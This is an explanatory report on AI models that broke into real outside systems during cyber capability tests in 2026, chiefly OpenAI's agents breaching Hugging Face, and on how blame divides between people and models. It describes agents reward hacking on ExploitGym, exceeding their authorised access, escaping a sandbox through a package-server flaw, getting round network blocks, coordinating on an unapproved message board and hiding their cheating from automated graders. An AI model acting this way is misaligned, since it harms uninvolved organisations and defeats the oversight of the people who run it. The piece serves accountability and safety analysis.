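# Human negligence or model capability: who is responsible when AI agents under test break into real systems

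## How AI models are tested for hacking ability, and what went wrong in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had acted on real computer systems without permission during tests of their hacking ability. In several cases the models broke into outsiders' systems, including those of a platform that hosts AI software and a company whose web address happened to match a made-up name in the test. No person had chosen those targets. In the dispute that followed, one side blamed the people who built, configured and watched the tests, while the other argued that the models' skill and conduct were causes in their own right. Judging between them requires knowing how such tests work and which safeguard failed in each case.

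### What the tests are for

Before releasing a model, its developer (the company that trains it and decides how to test and release it) needs to know how much it could help a criminal. The developer uses the test results to decide which safeguards to build. OpenAI gives this reason in the technical report it published on its own incident in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same one.

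In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Kimi K3 completed one practice network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models completed it in six or seven. NIST added that the practice network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not translate directly into success against a real company.

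The evaluator is the team that designs or runs a test. It may be the developer's own staff, a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), or an outside company. One such company, Irregular, was involved in most of the 2026 cases. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as thousands of simulated attacks or more, across several models, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. At that pace, no team of people can read everything the models do.

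### Agents, sandboxes and hidden flags

The system being tested is an agent, an AI model set up to take actions with software tools over many steps without a person approving each one. The agent types commands on a computer, reads the output and decides what to try next. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to the follow-up assessment that Anthropic (2026) published in September.

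Evaluators normally put the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet and other systems. The isolation is often incomplete. Many tasks require the agent to install extra software, so the operators leave a narrow, controlled opening for downloading it.

Inside the sandbox, the agent usually faces a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which it must break into a mock system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Human security specialists train on these exercises too. Anthropic began testing its models on them in February 2025, with a set of 40 challenges. Newer exercises are far more elaborate. In the Irregular scenario behind several of the 2026 incidents, the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in its database, starting with reconnaissance and ending with an attempt to avoid detection.

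Evaluators do not prescribe a method in these exercises, because they want to see what the model comes up with. They also make the mock systems realistic, since a model's performance against an obviously fake system would reveal little. As Anthropic points out, a realistic target therefore does not give the model clear evidence that it has left the exercise.

### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

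Models sold to the public have several protections against misuse by hackers. They are trained to refuse many harmful requests, and their developers also run classifiers, separate programs that monitor traffic and block what looks like an attack. These protections interfere with capability evaluations, which test the most a model can do. If a classifier blocks an attack halfway through, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model could have completed it.

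The testers removed more safeguards in some cases than in others. Anthropic ran its models without the usual classifiers and monitoring but left their safety training in place. OpenAI ran its models without classifiers and with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks, as it explained in its first public statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). AISI had the developers' classifiers disabled, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls such choices common practice in the field.

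This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it makes safety depend heavily on the remaining protections. Anthropic concedes that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and it later found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Measuring a model's skill requires removing filters that block attacks, but it doesn't prevent evaluators from monitoring for traffic that leaves the test and stopping the run when they detect it. Irregular says such monitoring is hard to build because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. That is true inside the mock network, but it is a weaker excuse where the evaluators intended no outside traffic at all.

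### ExploitGym

The most serious breach, OpenAI's, happened during a test called ExploitGym. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in May 2026. Academics at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Barbara campuses, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and Arizona State University designed the tasks and the method. Co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to their companies' models and helped run some of the experiments.

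ExploitGym tests whether an AI agent can turn a known flaw in a program, called a vulnerability, into a working attack, called an exploit. By itself, a vulnerability may do no more than make the program crash. Each of the 898 tasks starts from a real vulnerability: 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to build an attack that runs code with privileges it should not have.

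To pass, an agent must submit a flag that the researchers have placed where only a successful attack can reach it. A second AI agent must also read the record of the attempt and judge that the first one used the intended flaw, rather than a shortcut such as an easier flaw or an exploit that someone had already published. A pass is supposed to show that the model can get from a known weakness to control of the machine on its own. It does not show that the model is safe, and Wang and colleagues warn that a higher score means stronger exploitation ability, or more risk, and not necessarily a better model.

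In their experiments, which allowed two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 120, and the next best model passed 54. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, two months later, there were only 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident. The figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted any correct answer by any of its models. Its in-house version of the test also left out the second condition, so a correct flag counted however the agent had obtained it.

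Some of those 198 tasks may have no known solution. An agent that cannot solve a task the intended way may look for another. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI considers reward hacking a main cause of the breach, in which its models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to ExploitGym.

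### Three ways out of a test

In most of the 2026 cases, the connection to the outside was open because of a misconfiguration, meaning an unintended error in the setup. Anthropic's models were told that they had no internet access in an environment built by Irregular, when they did. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In its statement of 4 August on tests by outside evaluators, OpenAI (2026) described the same fault in an Irregular test of its own models. Meta also blamed an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The models in these tests could reach the outside without breaking through any barrier. Checking the connections before the tests could have prevented the breaches, and monitoring the network logs could have cut them short. Anthropic lists both among the measures that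 it and Irregular could have taken.

The parties disagree about whose mistake it was in the Kimi K3 case. Frontier Security, an American research firm, was testing the model with Inspect, a free toolkit from AISI, when the model reached the internet. According to Forkast, Frontier says it was using what it understood to be the default configuration. AISI says Inspect is designed to leave the degree of isolation up to the user. An open connection can thus result when a tool's maker and its user make different assumptions.

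In OpenAI's July breach, by contrast, the models broke through a barrier. The sandbox had no direct internet access. Its only opening was an internal server, running another company's software, from which the models could install software packages. The models got out by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in that software, a flaw that its maker didn't know about and for which no fix existed. Nobody could have fixed the flaw in advance, but OpenAI could have used several independent safeguards so that a single failure would not cause harm, a principle known as defence in depth. Its staff had also seen earlier signs of trouble with the same server.

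AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It found that in 10 of 122 runs with seven models, an agent used that access to act against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute stresses that no model escaped from a sandbox. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the mock networks to attack and several off-limits systems, but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

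Much of the press coverage groups these cases together as "escapes", which suggests that the model did something difficult. Examples include the headlines of The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026), although the first article explains that the connection was open and the model merely noticed it. Getting out took considerable skill in OpenAI's July case but almost none in the others. In those cases, the relevant questions are why the way out was open and what the model did once outside.

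### The disclosures of July and August 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems and that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Five days later, OpenAI identified its own test as the source.

| Date (2026) | Who disclosed it | How the test reached the outside | Who was affected |
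|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | The models broke through a barrier | Hugging Face, and four accounts on four other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Connection open by mistake | Three organisations; Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September |
| 4 August | AISI | Access allowed on purpose, then misused | GitHub and some of its users, including the maintainer of an open-source project; AISI found no resulting harm |
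| 4 August | OpenAI, on tests by AISI and Irregular | Allowed on purpose (AISI); open by mistake (Irregular) | One real website, in the Irregular test |
| 5 August | Meta, as Reuters reported | Connection open by mistake | One company, which Meta did not name |
| 6 August | Frontier Security, on Moonshot's Kimi K3, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported | Connection open; cause in dispute | Nobody; the model copied the answers from a public site |

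The same victim probably appears in more than one row, so the number of rows may overstate the number of victims. Irregular says that the disclosures after 30 July about its tests refer to the same underlying issue, and that models from several of its customers targeted the same real web domain, which matched its fictional company.

The table is also incomplete. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether the fault had affected other clients. It had affected Google, which later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a note by Willison (2026).

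### The question of responsibility

Meta attributed the breach to its contractor's error. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about Meta's own containment, its detection of anomalies, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Both can be right, because a contractor can make a mistake that its client should have caught. In other cases, the supplier of the faulty software, the maker of the testing toolkit, or even the victim could share the blame. Irregular remarks that the website its tests hit lacked several common security practices, and that most leading models could easily have broken into it.

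When such a test harms an outsider, the model's skill could either weaken or strengthen the case for holding its operators responsible. If the model finds a flaw that no human expert knew of, the operators may argue that they could not have foreseen the breach. But they ran the test because they suspected the model was that good, which is a reason to expect more care from them.

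## Three explanations of the breaches

Commentators on the 2026 breaches disagree mainly about what failed. Many security specialists blame the people who removed safeguards, built weak test environments and did not watch them closely. Others stress the conduct of the models, which did things nobody had told them to do. A third group thinks a breach required both a certain kind of model and a certain kind of environment, so it is a mistake to name either one as the cause. Few people hold only one of these views, and OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their accounts between July and September.

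### The case that people failed

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* included the remark, which Cools had made to AP News, according to Governance Intelligence. Cools added that the models followed the instructions in their prompt, and that describing them as agents acting on their own spares OpenAI some criticism.

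But switching off safeguards is common practice in capability evaluations, so it can't be the whole failure. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, argued that the models had changed, becoming strong enough for a failed test to reach real systems. Blaming people therefore requires showing that they did too little to make up for the missing safeguards.

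The security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that, to a security engineer, the incident is "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". Engineers have struggled with leaky sandboxes for over 30 years, Horatau writes, which is why web browsers now rely on defence in depth. OpenAI instead placed a model trained to find security flaws in an environment where every agent could reach one shared server, which could reach the internet. In Horatau's view, most mid-sized organisations would recognise this kind of failure in their own systems.

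OpenAI defends the shared server as a safety measure that kept agents from contacting public software sources directly. In its technical report, OpenAI adds that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given the threat as it then understood it. This explains why the server was there, but it is a weaker answer to Horatau's complaint that one compromised server undid the separation between all the agents.

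Other critics focus on supervision. Stephen Casper of Harvard noted that OpenAI had only just announced monitoring that assesses an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each step separately, and told Scientific American that such monitoring should be standard. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get so far.

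WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, published a similar verdict after OpenAI presented its timeline at the Black Hat security conference. The events ran from early May to late July, which undermines the idea that the attack was too fast to stop. The commentary blames "a human failing to control the AI agents involved" and lists several errors: someone forgot to supply a file that an early task required, nobody fully set the boundaries, and agents with unrelated tasks could communicate without raising an alarm. It also criticizes OpenAI for letting the agents adapt and set their own tasks, though this criticism rests on model behavior that no person had planned.

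Justin Cappos of New York University argued in the university's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. If so, the engineers' mistakes resulted partly from their superiors' decisions about speed and money.

### The dispute over "rogue"

Much of the anger concerned how OpenAI and the press described the breach. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" in a LinkedIn post, as Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* She wrote that she would have expected someone to go to prison, but the talk had turned to "model capabilities" and "rogue" models and away from what OpenAI had just done. Marcus Hutchins, a security specialist, said that if he had committed a felony hack, lawyers, not his marketing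 team, would have written his press release.

The word "rogue" came from headline writers at NPR and Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*), not from OpenAI's statement of 21 July, which called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Gebru's complaint still has some basis in the text, since OpenAI described the breach almost entirely in terms of what the models did and presented it as a case of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at Bayern's media lab, suggested in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that such framing could be a way to blur people's sense of what AI can do.

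In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts the charge of marketing. He notes that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company paused training after the incident, and he argues that no company would invent an incident that did it so much harm. He promises to retract this if the pause turns out to have had another reason. OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold in late August, which supports him. But Gebru's charge was that OpenAI had presented a real offence as an achievement, not that it had invented one, and a company can do that even when the incident harms it.

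People who argue over whether the models went "rogue" often mean different things by the word. Woodward takes it to mean running amok, and denies that this happened: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, will call the models rogue if the word means only that their behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He told Scientific American that breaking into an outside firm was clearly not an acceptable way to pass the test. Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, reserves the term for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

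OpenAI's models were rogue in Hobbhahn's sense but not in Hammond's, because OpenAI could still identify them and shut them down, and the company found no malicious aims behind what they did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan in July that the models never deviated from the goal OpenAI had set and that he saw no sign of an attempt to mislead users. But OpenAI later found that the models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, though it saw little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

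### The case that the models' conduct was a cause

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that the breach showed more autonomy than anyone had yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation. The agent had apparently chosen to target Hugging Face by itself. Shea-Blymyer compared the test to locking a student in a room with orders to do bad things and then leaving for the weekend. The student gets out, works out who has the answers and breaks into the teacher's house. In this comparison, the person who gave the orders and left is still partly responsible. But Cools's remark that the model followed its instructions is incomplete, because those instructions apparently didn't mention Hugging Face.

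Acting without direction is not in itself a fault in an exercise that prescribes no method, so people who hold this view call the conduct wrong because it was misaligned. A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developer or user did not intend. In its account of 26 August, OpenAI also called the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks and warned of "dangerous actions that no human directed". On a later page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company said it had first understood the breach primarily as a security issue, but had since concluded that the models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

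Three outside investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated the hack over several days on an unapproved message board.

Alexander thinks that people who object that the models were only trying to do what OpenAI had asked have misunderstood the worry. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into paperclips, and it too is doing what it was told. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander grants that a hacking test invites hacking, that OpenAI had removed some guardrails and that it may have botched the environment, but he treats these as mitigating factors. Instructions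 always leave a great deal unsaid, and he worries about systems that pursue success through whatever gaps remain.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-founded the safety nonprofit LawZero, told Nolan that as models become more autonomous and better at planning, they often explicitly break the rules that users give them. He was commenting on recent models in general, so his remark does not establish what happened at OpenAI. Comparing models in the same situation gives closer evidence, because they should all behave alike if the environment explains everything. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution, and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results carry over to real systems, but a gap that large is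 hard to attribute to the setup, which was the same for every model.

Blaming the model need not excuse the company, though Gebru feared it would, because companies train their models. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of the cheating. On this view, the human failure lies with the people who trained the model rather than those who set up the test. It is also harder to identify. An engineer can check whether a connection is open, but no one has a reliable procedure for checking that a model will behave well in every situation. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour and did not find one.

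### The case for a joint cause

Horatau also makes a second argument, which fits uneasily with the article's title. Horatau writes that almost everything OpenAI presents as a capability of the model is really a "joint property" of the model and the environment it ran in. The message board, which looks like a remarkable feat of coordination, is a good example. The agents needed no security flaw to create it, because OpenAI had given them all write access to a shared server. Without that access, these agents would have had no board. The model mattered too, because one less inclined to leave notes for others might never have used the access to make a board.

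OpenAI similarly attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that would not give up, and messages that drew other agents away from their own goals. People supplied the tasks, training made the models persistent, and the messages depended on both the models and the shared server. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also lists several causes in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, where he calls the episode a colossal failure of supervision and procedure, on top of failures of alignment and infrastructure.

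The best evidence for a joint cause comes from an experiment OpenAI ran after the breach. OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, then repeated the measurement with the standing instructions and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) used in ChatGPT. With the ChatGPT setup, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. Behaviour also changed a great deal when Anthropic kept the environment the same and changed the model. However, OpenAI's figure describes the best case, and the company has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer than its test systems.

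Anthropic's accounts moved towards this view in stages. On 30 July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it said the distinction was not perfectly sharp. It reasoned that the models had been misinformed about their internet access and had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they met were part of the simulation. It was also reassured that its most recent model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

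A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the model interpreted evidence in a way that let it carry on, and it was willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought that the test setup had contributed. In its September assessment, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. It still maintained that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

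Proper isolation can be enough to prevent a harm without its absence being the only cause. A locked door might have stopped a burglary, but the burglar still helped cause it. Unlike a burglar, a model cannot be taken to court or made to pay damages, so only people and organisations can be held responsible for the result, however much the model contributed.

A joint explanation can make this easy to forget. In July, Anthropic said it was following the practice of the blameless postmortem, an incident review that looks for failures in systems and procedures rather than blaming individuals. It wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to get repairs done, but the words "as if" leave open who was in fact responsible. Promising to fix everything also doesn't settle what the company owes to the people whose systems its models entered.

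### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers were discussing such cases long before these AI agents existed. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns changes its behaviour as it goes, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias argued that it would then be unjust to blame either of them, and that there is no one else to blame. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended the worry to autonomous weapons. He thought that neither the programmer nor the commanding officer nor the machine could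 fairly be blamed for a war crime.

Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replied that no technology creates such a gap by itself, because people decide whether to release a machine they cannot predict and who must answer for it. Sven Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argued that machines such as self-driving cars act together with humans who supervise them and can change or stop them, so responsibility falls mainly on those humans. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, thought that Matthias had run several problems together, including finding someone to blame, getting an explanation from the people involved, and getting institutions to account to the public. The companies' long reports of 2026 provide some explanation but do much less to establish who is to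 blame.

If Matthias is right about these breaches, an inquiry should find that people were careful at every stage and still could not have prevented them. The tests that someone had left connected to the internet fit this description poorly, because checking a connection did not require predicting what a model would do. Matthias's argument is more plausible in OpenAI's case, where no one could have named the flaw in advance, although OpenAI could foresee the general danger from the purpose of the test. How much his argument can excuse depends on whether that kind of foresight is enough for blame. Johnson's reply implies that it often is, because people choose to go ahead with a machine they cannot predict.

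In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) worried more about the wrong person being blamed than about no one being blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Her cases included the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

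If her idea holds for the 2026 breaches, blame will fall mainly on junior or outside people: the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that OpenAI's test could keep running, whoever forgot the missing file, or the contractor whose environment had an open connection. The executives who set the deadlines and budgets will get less of it. Meta at first attributed the breach to its testing partner's error, which fits this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far named no individual employee as the culprit, and Anthropic said that it shared the failure with its contractor.

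Cools and Gebru describe nearly the reverse of Elish's pattern. In her cases, a human gets the blame and the machine's reputation survives. They fear that people will blame the machine, as a "rogue" that nobody could control, and that the company will keep its reputation. Both could happen in the same case, if the press blames the model while the company internally blames an on-call engineer. The public would learn little from either about the people who decided how many safeguards the test should have.

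### Where the explanations part

Four questions separate the views from one another, and the answers differ from one breach to the next.

1. Did staff have warning? At OpenAI some of them did, since an internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, whereas Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection. A warning that staff failed to act on strengthens the case against people. It also counts as evidence about the models, because what the staff had noticed was the models' conduct.

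2. Would ordinary isolation have held? Anthropic believes that it would have prevented its own incidents. In OpenAI's case, Saxe and Horatau think that better separation would have limited the breach, while OpenAI stresses that it had tested the sandbox and that the models got past it by means of flaws nobody knew about. The more an ordinary precaution would have achieved, the less the models' exceptional skill explains.

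3. Did the models recognise a boundary and cross it anyway? One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and some other agents declined to take part. Anthropic's models had a worse guide to the boundary, because the company had given them false information about their internet access, though it now thinks that they also discounted good evidence. If the models simply could not tell where the exercise ended, the fault lies largely with whoever set it up.

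4. Should payment depend on fault? Gebru's talk of prison presupposes that somebody did wrong. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, offered Combs a different comparison: if a potent chemical ate through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, nobody would marvel at the chemical, and the public would demand accountability from the company. One can make that demand without first finding a careless employee. Even someone who thinks that OpenAI's staff took every reasonable precaution could hold that OpenAI, which chose to run the test, should bear the cost and not Hugging Face, which had no say in it.

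## What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

Three times between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents taking unauthorised actions on the company's network. Each time, the company let the work continue or restarted it soon afterwards. The third time was 5 July, and six days later agents broke into Hugging Face. Critics say OpenAI ignored its warnings. Different people saw different things, so that charge is easier to judge date by date.

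Almost everything public about these decisions comes from OpenAI, mainly from the technical report it published on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, and they had not seen its report before it came out. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents.

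### A server that the agents shared

The package server through which the models later got out ran JFrog's Artifactory software. OpenAI kept each agent in its own container, a separate software environment, but agents working on unrelated tasks could reach the same server.

Many of the agents also used the same login, which weakened the separation. A shared login makes it harder to tell which agent did what, and an agent that finds a way to abuse it can pass the method on to all the others.

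Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving agents access to such a server was "entirely unnecessary". In his view, agents should request packages from human operators or other agents, who would put them in a read-only location. That arrangement would have closed both the agents' message board and their route to the internet, though it would probably have slowed the work.

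Monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, according to OpenAI's later report. Keirstead was therefore wrong to suspect, judging from OpenAI's short first statement, that nobody was monitoring the environment. But OpenAI already used software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, and it concedes that it did not run these monitors on the evaluations that led to the breach.

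The staff also seem to have lacked a clear rule for halting a test. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. If those rules were still being written in August, the people on call in June had to rely mostly on their own judgement.

### Late May: one team notices

The trouble began on 8 May, during a training run, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. The agent tried and failed to get them through the package server, but discovered that it could leave files there. Four days later, another agent, missing a file it needed, left a note asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added their own.

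By 26 May, agents had found a way to make the server fetch material from the internet for them. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest warning that OpenAI says its staff noticed. The company has not said which team it was, whether the team told anyone, or what anyone did about it.

The board and the server it used were still online when OpenAI began training a new and highly persistent model on 11 June, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference. The new model could reach the server and read the messages that earlier models had left there. This model apparently drove most of the later attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had responded in late May, it might have changed what the model learned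 as well as closing a hole in the network.

OpenAI's investigation also found that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run used login credentials exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July breach. But this unauthorised use of Hugging Face accounts happened more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems, and there is no sign that anyone noticed it at the time.

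### 27 June: the run continues

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and linked it to agents that were using the server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

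Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among the signals that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". "Missed" is too strong here, since the responders investigated the alert and found its source. But they do not seem to have discovered that the agents had administrator access, which the agents kept using until 4 July.

OpenAI has not explained the advice. The most likely explanation is that activity resembling hacking is expected in a hacking test. But this activity was out of place even there, because each ExploitGym task gives an agent one flawed program to attack and does not require scanning the company's network or exchanging notes with agents on other tasks.

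### 5 to 7 July: a compromise, a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it stopped working. Another alert followed the next day, and this time responders found a user account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with changed settings and other signs that agents had taken administrator-level control.

On the same day, OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, staff had rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, removed the shared login from new research runs and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

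Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

OpenAI's report states that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at this point about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. That may clear the leaders of knowingly taking the risk, but it is a weaker defence of the company, because other employees did know. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had linked the June alert to it only eight days before. The knowledge had not reached the leaders who needed it, although escalation procedures exist to pass it on.

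The leaders also knew enough without the message board. They knew that agents under test had taken over a server that connected the test environment to the internet. They were about to rerun a test of how well agents exploit software flaws, and the agents would be able to reach a repaired version of the same server.

OpenAI's other defence is that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. This is well supported. Willison noted in July that JFrog's release notes for the corrected version credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. The flaw that let agents out after the restart was also different from the one OpenAI had just closed. It would therefore be unfair to say that staff left a known hole open, but they did keep an arrangement in which one faulty program was enough to connect the agents to the internet. After 5 July they had new evidence that this program had serious faults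 and that their agents could find them.

### 8 to 13 July: the breach

The repairs held for about a day. Shortly after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server, and later that day they set up a new message board. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from reaching the internet, but the agent then got round them through the server. OpenAI does not say whether the block raised an alarm.

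On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts that somebody had left exposed online and posted them on the board. Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, on 11 July and remained active there until 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Many of these started work only after the attack had begun, because OpenAI's experiments launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack by then. The company reports no alert between 5 July and 19 July.

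OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it uses now would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The version it had in early July might have done worse, because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what kind of behaviour to look for. But in the reasoning excerpts OpenAI published, the agents often said bluntly what they were doing, so even a cruder monitor would have had plenty to find.

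### The damage at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that its services used. The intruder had moved through several internal clusters, or groups of linked machines, over a weekend, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it verified that the software it publishes was clean. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers or partners. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists.

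OpenAI later gave a more specific account, which sounds worse. Its agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code storage and staff messaging system. They downloaded four private code repositories and a large private file from a user's account, and copied some private data to public pages on the site.

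The two accounts are compatible, but the first gives a narrow finding that can sound reassuring. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if no unauthorised package went out, the intruder may still have been able to change things. According to OpenAI's report, agents did modify one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to it, although the change never reached a release.

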